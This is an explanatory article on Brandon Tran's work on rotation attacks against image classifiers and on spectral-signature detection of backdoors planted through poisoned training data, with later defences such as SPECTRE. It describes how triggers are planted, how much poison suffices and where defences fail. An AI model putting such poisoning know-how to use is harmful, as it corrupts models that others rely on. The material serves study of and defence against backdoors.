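# Brandon Tran's research on backdoor detection and adversarial examples

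## Who is Brandon Tran, and what did the early work on rotated images find?

Brandon Tran is a mathematician by training. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Tran studied how image-recognition systems fail when someone alters their input pictures or training data. Tran worked in the group of Aleksander Madry (Mądry in some papers), an MIT professor who studies *adversarial robustness*, which is whether a model still gives the right answer when an opponent chooses the input. One of Tran's papers deals with rotated and shifted pictures, another with tampered training data, and a third with why tiny changes to a picture can mislead a model.

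ML Anthology's *Tran, Brandon*, an entry in an online index of machine-learning papers, lists five publications, all from 2018 and 2019. Tran is first author of one, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which presented a method for finding tampered training data. Tran is second of five authors on the study of rotated images, though a note on the title page gives Logan Engstrom, Tran and Dimitris Tsipras equal credit. Tran is fifth of six on two 2019 papers, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. The remaining publication, a discussion of the *Bugs* paper, lists its twelve authors alphabetically.

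Tran had a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the 2018 paper's acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of $1,430,000 over three years to MIT for Madry's work on adversarial robustness, as a means of improving AI safety. In May 2020 Tran completed the thesis *Building and using robust representations in image classification*, which MIT (2020) listed among the doctorates in mathematics in that year's commencement program. The papers and the thesis are the available record of Tran's views, but the papers are all joint work, so their claims are as much those of Tran's co-authors as Tran's own.

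### The basic concepts

An *image classifier* is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The classifiers in Tran's papers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on labelled examples to reduce the *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and that list is the image's *representation* at that layer. Researchers usually think early layers detect edges and later layers detect larger, more meaningful patterns. Two photographs of cats may differ at nearly every pixel and still have similar representations near the end of the network.

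An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly and that the model gets wrong, though a person usually sees no relevant difference. The standard remedy is *adversarial training*, also called robust training. Each training step searches for the small change to a picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed picture with its correct label.

Adversarial examples target a model that has already been trained. In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the training data to change the behaviour of a model that someone else will train on it. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker plants this way. The model acts normally unless an input contains a chosen *trigger*, such as one coloured pixel in a particular spot, in which case it returns the label the attacker wanted.

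Tran and his coauthors ran their experiments on standard image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include airplanes, birds, cats, frogs and trucks. Each class has 5,000 training images, and another 10,000 images across all classes are for testing. ImageNet is much harder to classify, and in its usual form has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

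### Turning and shifting the picture

Researchers who study adversarial examples have to decide which changes to an image count as slight. They had mostly settled on comparing images pixel by pixel. An attack could change a picture x into x′ if the distance between them, ‖x − x′‖ₚ, was at most some small number ε. In the common ℓ∞ version, no pixel value could change by more than ε.

The rule is convenient but excludes many cases. When a photograph is tilted by a few degrees, a person sees the same scene, yet so many pixels change that the distance can be large. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied these excluded cases in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, which they first posted in December 2017 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with showing, in 2015, that small rotations and translations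 cause errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They wanted to know how hard an attacker must search for a damaging rotation, which methods find one, and what a defender can do about it.

The attack has three parameters. The attacker turns the picture about its centre by an angle θ and then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

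The attacker may rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width or height. The shift limit is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for the 299-by-299 ImageNet pictures. Black pixels fill the uncovered space. Within these limits, the attacker looks for the values of θ, δu and δv that maximize the loss.

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of finding rotations and shifts that fool a network. Gradient search starts from random values and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, all evenly spaced, for a total of 775 transformations of each picture. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in per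 cent, of networks with ordinary training.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The main result, in the bottom row, is that accuracy falls from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. But the second row may matter more in practice, because cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre even without an attacker. A single random transformation lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than thirty percentage points.

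Rotating images reduces accuracy more than shifting them, and combining the two reduces it far more than either alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 66% with a grid of shifts, 25% with a grid of rotations, and 3% with both combined.

The classifiers fail even when the whole picture stays in the frame, so missing content does not explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation could cut anything off, and training new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 7% on CIFAR-10 and to 15% on ImageNet, where it was lower than in the original test.

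The argument depends only on a person giving the rotated picture the same label, and it is hard to deny that people would do so for photographs of trucks and frogs. It is still fair to object to calling a 30-degree rotation "slight", since anyone would notice the tilt.

### Why gradient search failed

Gradient search is the standard way to find pixel-by-pixel changes that fool a classifier, and it works. Earlier researchers had found that searches from different starting points end at about the same high loss, which suggests that each comes close to the worst case. But gradient search works poorly for rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy only to 63%, while grid search reduced it to 3%.

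The second row of the table gives a comparison for that 63%. After 200 steps of gradient search, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers were about as accurate as after a single random transformation. Gradient search had a clear advantage over a random transformation only on MNIST, and even there, trying ten random ones worked better for the attacker.

Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search failed because of the shape of the loss. When they plotted the loss for individual pictures across different angles and shifts, they saw a rugged surface with many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the peak is low. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but they are separated by large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that cause errors are also scattered, so a picture may get the wrong label at one angle, the right label a little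 further on, and then the wrong one again.

Tran and his coauthors suspect that this ruggedness is so damaging because there are so few parameters. Having so few parameters also makes the grid search feasible, since nobody could try every way of adjusting thousands of pixels.

Anyone who tests a defence with gradients alone may greatly overestimate its robustness. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they would have reported a worst-case accuracy of 63%, which is sixty points too high. An attacker also doesn't need to know the network's inner workings. Worst-of-10 requires only ten chances to submit a picture and look at the output, and it lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20%.

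### What helped and what did not

Existing adversarial training did not carry over to rotated images. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained against ℓ∞ changes. On MNIST, such a network had 1% accuracy under grid search, compared with 26% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, 6% against 3%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 80%.

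Training of this kind shows the network pictures in which every pixel stays within ε of its original value. A rotated picture usually lies far outside that range, so the training doesn't directly teach the network to handle it. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses, which is further evidence that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

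The next idea was to randomly rotate and shift the training pictures, a common practice called *data augmentation*. This nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a good deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76% to 66%.

So the authors turned to adversarial training over the rotations themselves. Ideally one would train the network on the worst transformation of every picture at every step:

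minimise, over the network's adjustable numbers, the average of max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y),

where T is the transformation, y the correct label, L the loss, and the maximum runs over all allowed values of δu, δv and θ. Nobody can afford that maximum. A full grid at each step would multiply training time by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and gradient search does not find it. Worst-of-10 serves as a rough substitute: draw ten random transformations of the picture, run the network on each, and train on the one with the highest loss. Training then takes about six times as long.

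The other defence leaves training alone and acts when the model is in use. The program makes several random copies of the incoming picture, each turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, classifies all of them and returns the most frequent label. The idea relies on the gap between random and worst-case transformations. For most pictures only a small share of the 775 positions causes an error, so an attacker who has found a bad position will often lose it again when the defender nudges the picture. (For a significant minority, a fifth or more of the positions are bad, and there the vote has less to work with.)

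The next table shows accuracy under grid search, again in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Adversarial training against pixel changes | 1.2 | 6.0 | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts in training | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10 training plus voting (best model) | 98 | 82 | 56 |

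Most of the improvement came from the training. Voting alone took the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 3% to only 8%, while cutting its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 80%, and it made results on MNIST worse. Adding voting to a network with worst-of-10 training gained about ten more points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training also avoided the drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures that ordinary augmentation caused, keeping it at 76%.

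These figures are upper limits. The grid covers only 775 points in a continuous range, and a more damaging angle may lie between them, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower. The 56% on ImageNet is also about twenty points below an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that full robustness would require changes to network design as well as training, and they proposed a broader measure of similarity that combines pixel distances with rotations and shifts. Madry later cited the study in keynote slides to illustrate how hard it is to specify which changes a model should withstand.

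### Do newer vision models still have the problem?

Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that they do, though in a form that looks milder. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) examined large networks that produce general-purpose image representations, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Moving the picture by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera might, significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images. Some networks are designed to resist *cyclic* shifts, in which whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the other, but realistic one-pixel shifts still led to errors in those networks 11% of the time. Shifman and Weiss proposed a method that brought the figure for leading models below 5% but lowered accuracy by about one point.

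Redesigning networks has since brought some progress. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer (the type of network behind many current image models) whose architecture is built to tolerate shifts. In worst-case tests with realistic shifts on ImageNet, it was more accurate than several standard transformers. This result fits the conjecture about network design, at least for shifts.

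Many people now use image recognition through vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested several of these models on small, harmless changes to images. In one example, a cyclic shift of two pixels changed the answer to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" from yes to no. On 560 images, they tried eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels and two rotations, 30 degrees each way. At least one shift changed the answer on 19% of images for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one rotation changed it on 15% and 16%, respectively.

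Some of those changes are reasonable, because the test set includes questions whose answers may depend on the image's tilt, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. But when Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out such questions and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on images rotated through a full circle, many of its answers to the remaining questions also changed.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model from a newer generation. Shifting the image changed the model's answer at least once for about 17% of images, and rotating it did so for also about 17%. Larger models scored higher on the questions but were no more stable.

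These percentages can't be compared directly with the 3% and 31% from 2017, so they don't show that the problem has shrunk. Engstrom and colleagues searched 775 combinations of rotations and shifts and counted correct answers. The newer studies try a handful of positions, one kind of change at a time, and count changed answers, which aren't necessarily wrong. In the tests by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so average accuracy barely changed even though individual answers did. The models are also ageing. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from May 2024, and the results don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

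*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) describes a related test, harder than giving a steady answer, in which models receive two images and must decide whether the second could be a rotated copy of the first. The models' vision components produce similar representations for rotations of up to 30 degrees, so the necessary information seems to be present. Yet the full models often fail to recognise the rotated copy. Closed commercial models do better than open ones but also fail.

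## How do spectral signatures expose poisoned training data?

In 2018 Tran and colleagues studied attackers who tamper with a network's training data, whereas the rotation study concerned pictures shown to a finished network. Their threat model follows 2017 work by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. The attacker can alter the training data and knows which network the user will train and how, but the user does the training.

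The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the network assign one chosen label, the target class, to any picture containing a trigger. For example, the attacker puts one grey pixel near the bottom right of some airplane pictures, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. On CIFAR-10, 250 such pictures among 5,000 genuine birds are often enough to plant the backdoor. The resulting network classifies 92–93% of ordinary test pictures correctly, as a clean network does, but labels most airplanes with the grey pixel as birds.

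Measuring accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor, and a person inspecting the image could mistake the trigger pixel for part of a cloud. Adversarial training against small pixel changes doesn't help much either, because a trigger pixel can take any value.

### Why the trigger stands out inside the network

An attacker can poison training data by changing one pixel in pictures of airplanes and labelling them "bird". Only that pixel supports the label, so a network that fits these examples has to give it more weight than the wings and the fuselage. Tran and colleagues argue that the later layers therefore amplify this trigger until it dominates the representation of any picture that contains it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which still uses their method, describes poisoned examples as geometrically more aligned with one another than with the clean examples of their class.

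Jerry Li, the paper's second author, calls this intuitive argument "purely heuristic and non-rigorous" in *Principled Approaches to Robust Machine Learning and Beyond* (2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the work.

Some of the missing mathematics arrived eight years later. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes by computing

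f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear rule. The squared term responds to the input's component along the direction u. Training on clean data gives β = 0, so the squared term vanishes. Poisoned data makes β nonzero, and if u points along the trigger, the squared term detects the trigger. Its effect on the output grows with the fourth power of the trigger's strength, while the linear rule's effect grows only with the second power. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes.

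The difference matters most when few examples are poisoned. If an attacker uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong with a linear rule, but only about three times as strong with the squared term. On data modelled on MNIST digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. However, Seddik and Seddik assume that u already points along the trigger, and they analyse a single neuron, which is much simpler than an image classifier. Their result supports the claim about amplification but does not guarantee that a defender can find the poisoned examples.

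The test fails without amplification. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, and a one-pixel trigger changes only three of them. Pictures of birds differ from one another far more than that in background, lighting and pose. Even when Tran and colleagues turned off data augmentation to keep the trigger in the same place, the signal in the raw pixels was too weak to detect.

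### The idea from robust statistics

The test comes from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data that someone may have corrupted. Researchers have worked on this since the 1960s, but efficient methods for high-dimensional data date only from the last decade, according to the MIT lecture notes *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026).

Li explains why checking points one at a time doesn't work. In d dimensions, a typical point from a standard bell-shaped distribution lies about √d from the average. When d is in the hundreds, nearly all clean points lie in a thin shell far from the centre, so an outlier in the same shell can't be distinguished from them by its distance. Yet if a fraction ε of the points are outliers shifted in the same direction, they can move the average by about ε√d.

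The solution is to look at the points together. A small group of points can move the average a long way only if they lie far out in a common direction, which makes the data vary unusually much in that direction. This extra variance is the spectral signature. (The "spectrum" is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction.) The University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) explains to students that a small top eigenvalue certifies that outliers have not corrupted the average, while a large one gives a direction in which to look for them.

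Li and five colleagues had built an algorithm on this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Their *filter* finds the direction of greatest variance and stops if the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce. Otherwise it removes the points that lie too far out in that direction and starts again. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) traces the removal step to earlier work on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data.

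### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues apply one round of this filter to a network's representations. The user has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

1. Train a network on the full, possibly poisoned training set.
2. For each class, run all its training pictures through the network and record their representations at one late layer.
3. Subtract the class average from each representation.
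4. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting table of numbers. This is the direction of length 1 along which the representations vary most.
5. Give each picture an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², where R(xᵢ) is the picture's representation and R̂ the class average. The score is the squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from every class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
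7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose the attacker has added 250 poisoned pictures to the bird class and the user guesses that number correctly. The algorithm then removes 375 pictures from each class, because the user doesn't know which class is the target. At best, the 375 removed from the bird class consist of all 250 poisoned pictures and 125 clean ones. The other nine classes lose 375 clean pictures each. In total, the user discards at least 3,500 clean pictures, or 7% of the clean training set.

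The original filter removes data only if the variance is suspicious, whereas this version always removes its quota, even from an unpoisoned dataset.

### How far apart must the two groups be?

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes the method as one of the first backdoor defences with a theoretical motivation. The theory gives a condition under which the outlier scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

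Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W that of the poisoned ones, with averages μ_D and μ_W. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be a ceiling on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues state that the test works if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Here "works" means that some cutoff distance from the class average, measured along v, has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples within it.

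When a smaller fraction of the data is poisoned, the averages must be further apart. At ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 120σ², so the distance between them must be about 11σ. At ε = 0.10, it is 60σ², and a distance of about 7.7σ is enough.

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixed class, Σ_F. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W. The class average lies between the two group averages, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean one and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. Adding the variation within each group to the variation between them gives

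Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The last term is the spectral signature, extra variance along the line that joins the two averages.

Because of that term, the variance in the direction of Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v is at least as large, since v is the direction of greatest variance. But the first two terms can contribute no more than σ² to it. Therefore

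ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)².

The separation condition means that σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this and rearranging gives

(v · Δ)² ≥ (1 − 1/(6(1 − ε)))‖Δ‖²,

which is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖² whenever ε is below one half. So v points largely along Δ, although the algorithm was never told which examples are poisoned, and most of the gap between the groups is visible along v.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that in any one direction, at most a share ε of a group lies further than σ/√ε from the group's average. At ε = 0.05 that distance is 4.47σ, and the clean and poisoned averages are at least 9.95σ apart along v. If they are exactly that far apart, the clean average is 0.50σ from the class average and the poisoned average is 9.45σ from it. All but a share ε of the clean examples then lie within 4.97σ of the class average, and all but a share ε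 of the poisoned ones lie beyond 4.98σ, which leaves just enough room for a cutoff between them. At ε = 0.10 these bounds overlap slightly, and the constant 6 would have to be about 7.4 to separate them. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them. Their version for a finite training set uses 10 instead of 6.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's measurements do not meet it. In one attack, the poisoned pictures were cars labelled as cats, and they moved the class average by 7.3 units. If 500 of them were added to 5,000 cats, as in the paper's plots, they made up one eleventh of the class, so the gap between the poisoned and clean averages was eleven times that shift, or about 81 units. The clean cats had a standard deviation of about 14.4 units in their widest direction, so the gap was at most 5.6σ. For airplanes labelled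 as birds, the same calculation gives at most 4.0σ. The condition would require 8.1σ in both cases. Detection still worked, probably because Chebyshev's inequality allows for much more extreme outliers than real representations contain.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. Most triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L with a random colour and position. They used a ResNet, a common image classifier design, and took the representations from its second-to-last block of layers, where the method removed the most poisoned pictures on average. The table shows one trigger for each of four pairs. "Success" is the percentage of 1,000 triggered test pictures that the network assigns to the target class.

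| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Success before | Poisoned pictures left | Success after retraining | Success on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes as birds | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Airplanes as birds | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 88.8 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
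| Ships as frogs | 500 | 93.7 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horses as deer | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Horses as deer | 500 | 99.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The last column is there because even a clean network makes mistakes, and some of them happen to be the ones the attacker wants. The value in that column is 8% for one trigger.

The full results cover 18 triggers, each at both poison levels. The algorithm removed every poisoned picture in 20 of the 36 runs. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than a clean model's, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%.

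The top row of the table shows the weakest result. Of the 375 "birds" that the algorithm removed, 193 were poisoned and 182 were genuine, and 57 poisoned pictures stayed in the training set. Attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Evidently, a defender only has to remove enough poisoned pictures that the rest can't install the backdoor.

The four runs in which ten or more poisoned examples survived the defence all had attack success rates below 90% beforehand. That fits the amplification argument, since a network that has only partly learned a trigger should also amplify it less. The method may work best against strong backdoors.

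A second network design, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisoned pictures, and at most 23 of them remained. In many cases, 250 poisoned pictures were too few to plant a backdoor in VGG. Tran reported in the 2020 thesis that adversarial training often makes poisoned data significantly easier to detect.

### Harmless outliers and the reviewers' objections

Any small group of images whose representations lie far from the rest of their class adds the same kind of term to the covariance Σ_F as poisoned images do, even if every image in the group is genuine and correctly labeled.

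Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues had already seen the filter remove genuine data in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). They took genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which forms a rough map of Europe when plotted along its two main directions of variation, and added fake points that ruined the map. The filter removed most of the fakes and restored the map, but it also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset was mostly Western European and included only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers.

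Tran and colleagues also tested whether a varied class could hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. In all eight runs the algorithm removed every poisoned picture, and after retraining the attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. When they reversed the attack and labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most six poisoned pictures remained.

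That is good evidence that the method can work on a mixed class. But cats and dogs are two large groups of equal size, and training on a shared label doesn't require the network to distinguish them. The algorithm could still remove most of a rare and unusual group, like the four people from Turkey, without much effect on average accuracy, which is the only accuracy on clean pictures that the paper reports.

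One NeurIPS reviewer made a similar complaint about the paper by Tran and colleagues. After reading their reply, the reviewer still objected that they had not tested harmless outliers or classes with strongly distinct subgroups. The reviewer did not find dog breeds a convincing example, because intermediate breeds fill the space between a chihuahua and a Great Dane. The reviewer rated the paper just below the threshold for acceptance, but the conference accepted it.

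The same reviewer noticed a contradiction that is still in the published version. The paper presents 250 poisoned pictures as enough for a successful attack, then says 250 were too few to meet its own standard of roughly 90% success in its two illustrated examples. Another reviewer asked whether the singular-vector step would scale to large datasets. This is probably the least serious objection, since Li notes that a round of the filter takes nearly linear time, and the user has to train the network twice anyway.

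Two reviewers also asked how an attacker would get around the defence. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the network and its training, but the attackers in the experiments did not use that knowledge. They picked a shape, a colour and a position for the backdoor pattern, and did nothing to keep the poisoned representations close to the clean ones. Tran and colleagues argued that spectral signatures present "a certain barrier" to designing a backdoor, but they did not test how hard it would be to overcome. Lecture slides from Madry's MIT course list the method among existing defences that are "not there (yet?)".

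## How well has the spectral defence held up?

Researchers still use the 2018 test as a standard baseline for new backdoor attacks and defences. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes it as widely used across various domains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks*, ran it on networks built from quantum circuits. The test has removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly untouched, even on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the original experiments.

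### SPECTRE: discounting ordinary variation

The 2018 algorithm searches for poison only along the direction in which a class varies most. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed that this direction often reflects ordinary differences between clean pictures, while the poison lies along a direction in which the class varies little.

Suppose clean pictures of deer have a standard deviation of 10 units along a "background" direction and 1 unit along a "trigger" direction. Poisoned pictures make up 5% of the class and lie 5 units away from the clean ones along the trigger direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 2.2. The variance along the background direction is 100, so the 2018 algorithm picks the background direction and misses the poisoned pictures. If the defender first divides the data along each direction by the standard deviation of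 the clean pictures, the variance becomes 1 along the background direction and about 2.2 along the trigger direction, which now has the larger variance.

The difficulty is that nobody knows which pictures are clean. If the defender rescales by the variance of the whole class, poison included, every direction ends up with a variance of exactly 1 and the signature disappears. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics to estimate what the clean data alone would look like:

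1. Reduce each representation to its components along the k directions of greatest variance. The full representation has 4,096 numbers, and about 5,000 pictures per class are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean pictures, using a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017.
3. Rescale each reduced representation h to h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂), a step known as whitening.
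4. Give each picture an outlier score and remove the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned pictures.

The score is also new. With Σ̃ as the covariance of the rescaled data, it is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q),  where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

At α = 0 the score weights every direction equally, and as α grows it approaches the 2018 version, which uses only the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In one test with 500 poisoned pictures, scoring the rescaled data along the top direction alone left 118 of them in the training set, while α = 4 left none.

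SPECTRE chooses k by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the highest average score. It also compares these averages across classes to identify the target class, and was right in every test where the attack worked on more than a third of triggered pictures. Knowing the target class lets the defender avoid throwing away clean pictures from the other nine classes.

The next table shows the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after each defence and retraining. The poisoned pictures were trucks labelled as deer.

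| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No defence | 2018 method | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

The top row matches the 2018 paper, but the second row does not. The two teams used different triggers and possibly different layers, which may explain the mismatch.

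In the third row, the 2018 method appears to have worsened the result. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the method removing clean pictures. But it removed fewer than 190 of about 5,000, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the rise.

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on 125 poisoned pictures with a one-pixel trigger. It removed 124 of them when they rescaled by a robust estimate of the covariance, 51 when they used the ordinary covariance, and none when they didn't rescale.

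SPECTRE's mathematical guarantee applies when clean representations follow a bell-shaped distribution, but real ones do so only roughly. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022), Wang, Hayase and colleagues later gave what they call the first theoretical justification for defences of this type, under simplified conditions.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, and training may never stop. They let attackers control 3% of participants and trained a digit classifier for 12,000 rounds. Each defence they tried let a little poison through in each round, and the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% against all of them, though most slowly against SPECTRE. The few poisoned examples left after filtering did no harm in the single training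 runs of 2018, but their effect builds up over thousands of rounds.

Their remedy is to train a second model on filtered data, stop its training early, and use it only when the main model predicts the target class. This cut the attack's success rate by 95–99% on the digit data.

### A less favourable comparison

Madry's group returned to the subject in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which compared several defences against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four were *dirty-label* attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned pictures, as in the 2018 paper. The other four were *clean-label* attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

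The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the retrained network still classified correctly after Khaddaj and colleagues added the trigger to all of them. A higher figure means a better defence. A tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class anyway, so a figure near 10% means the attacker has almost complete control.

| Attack | Poison share | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Khaddaj and colleagues |
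|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 85.1 |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | no result | 83.1 |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 84.1 |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7 | 13.3 | no result | 83.7 |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 84.8 |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 71.7 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 84.0 |
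| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 84.7 |

In one clean-label test, spectral signatures raised accuracy from 41.9% to 85.6%, close to the network's 87% on ordinary pictures. In two of the dirty-label tests, they raised it only from 19.9% to 31.0% and from 10.7% to 13.3%. These failures are more surprising than failures on clean-label attacks would be, because Tran and colleagues developed the method on dirty-label attacks.

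Comparisons with the 2018 results need some caution because Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm and used a smaller network. They also used different amounts of poison. They define an attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set, so 1.5% would be 750 pictures and 5% would be 2,500, compared with 250 or 500 in 2018.

The method did worse at a 5% poisoning rate than at 1.5%, although the 2018 theorem implies that detection should get easier as the poisoned share grows, because it requires less separation between poisoned and clean representations. Either the two lay too close together in this network, or the new version differed in some important detail, such as the layer or the number of pictures removed.

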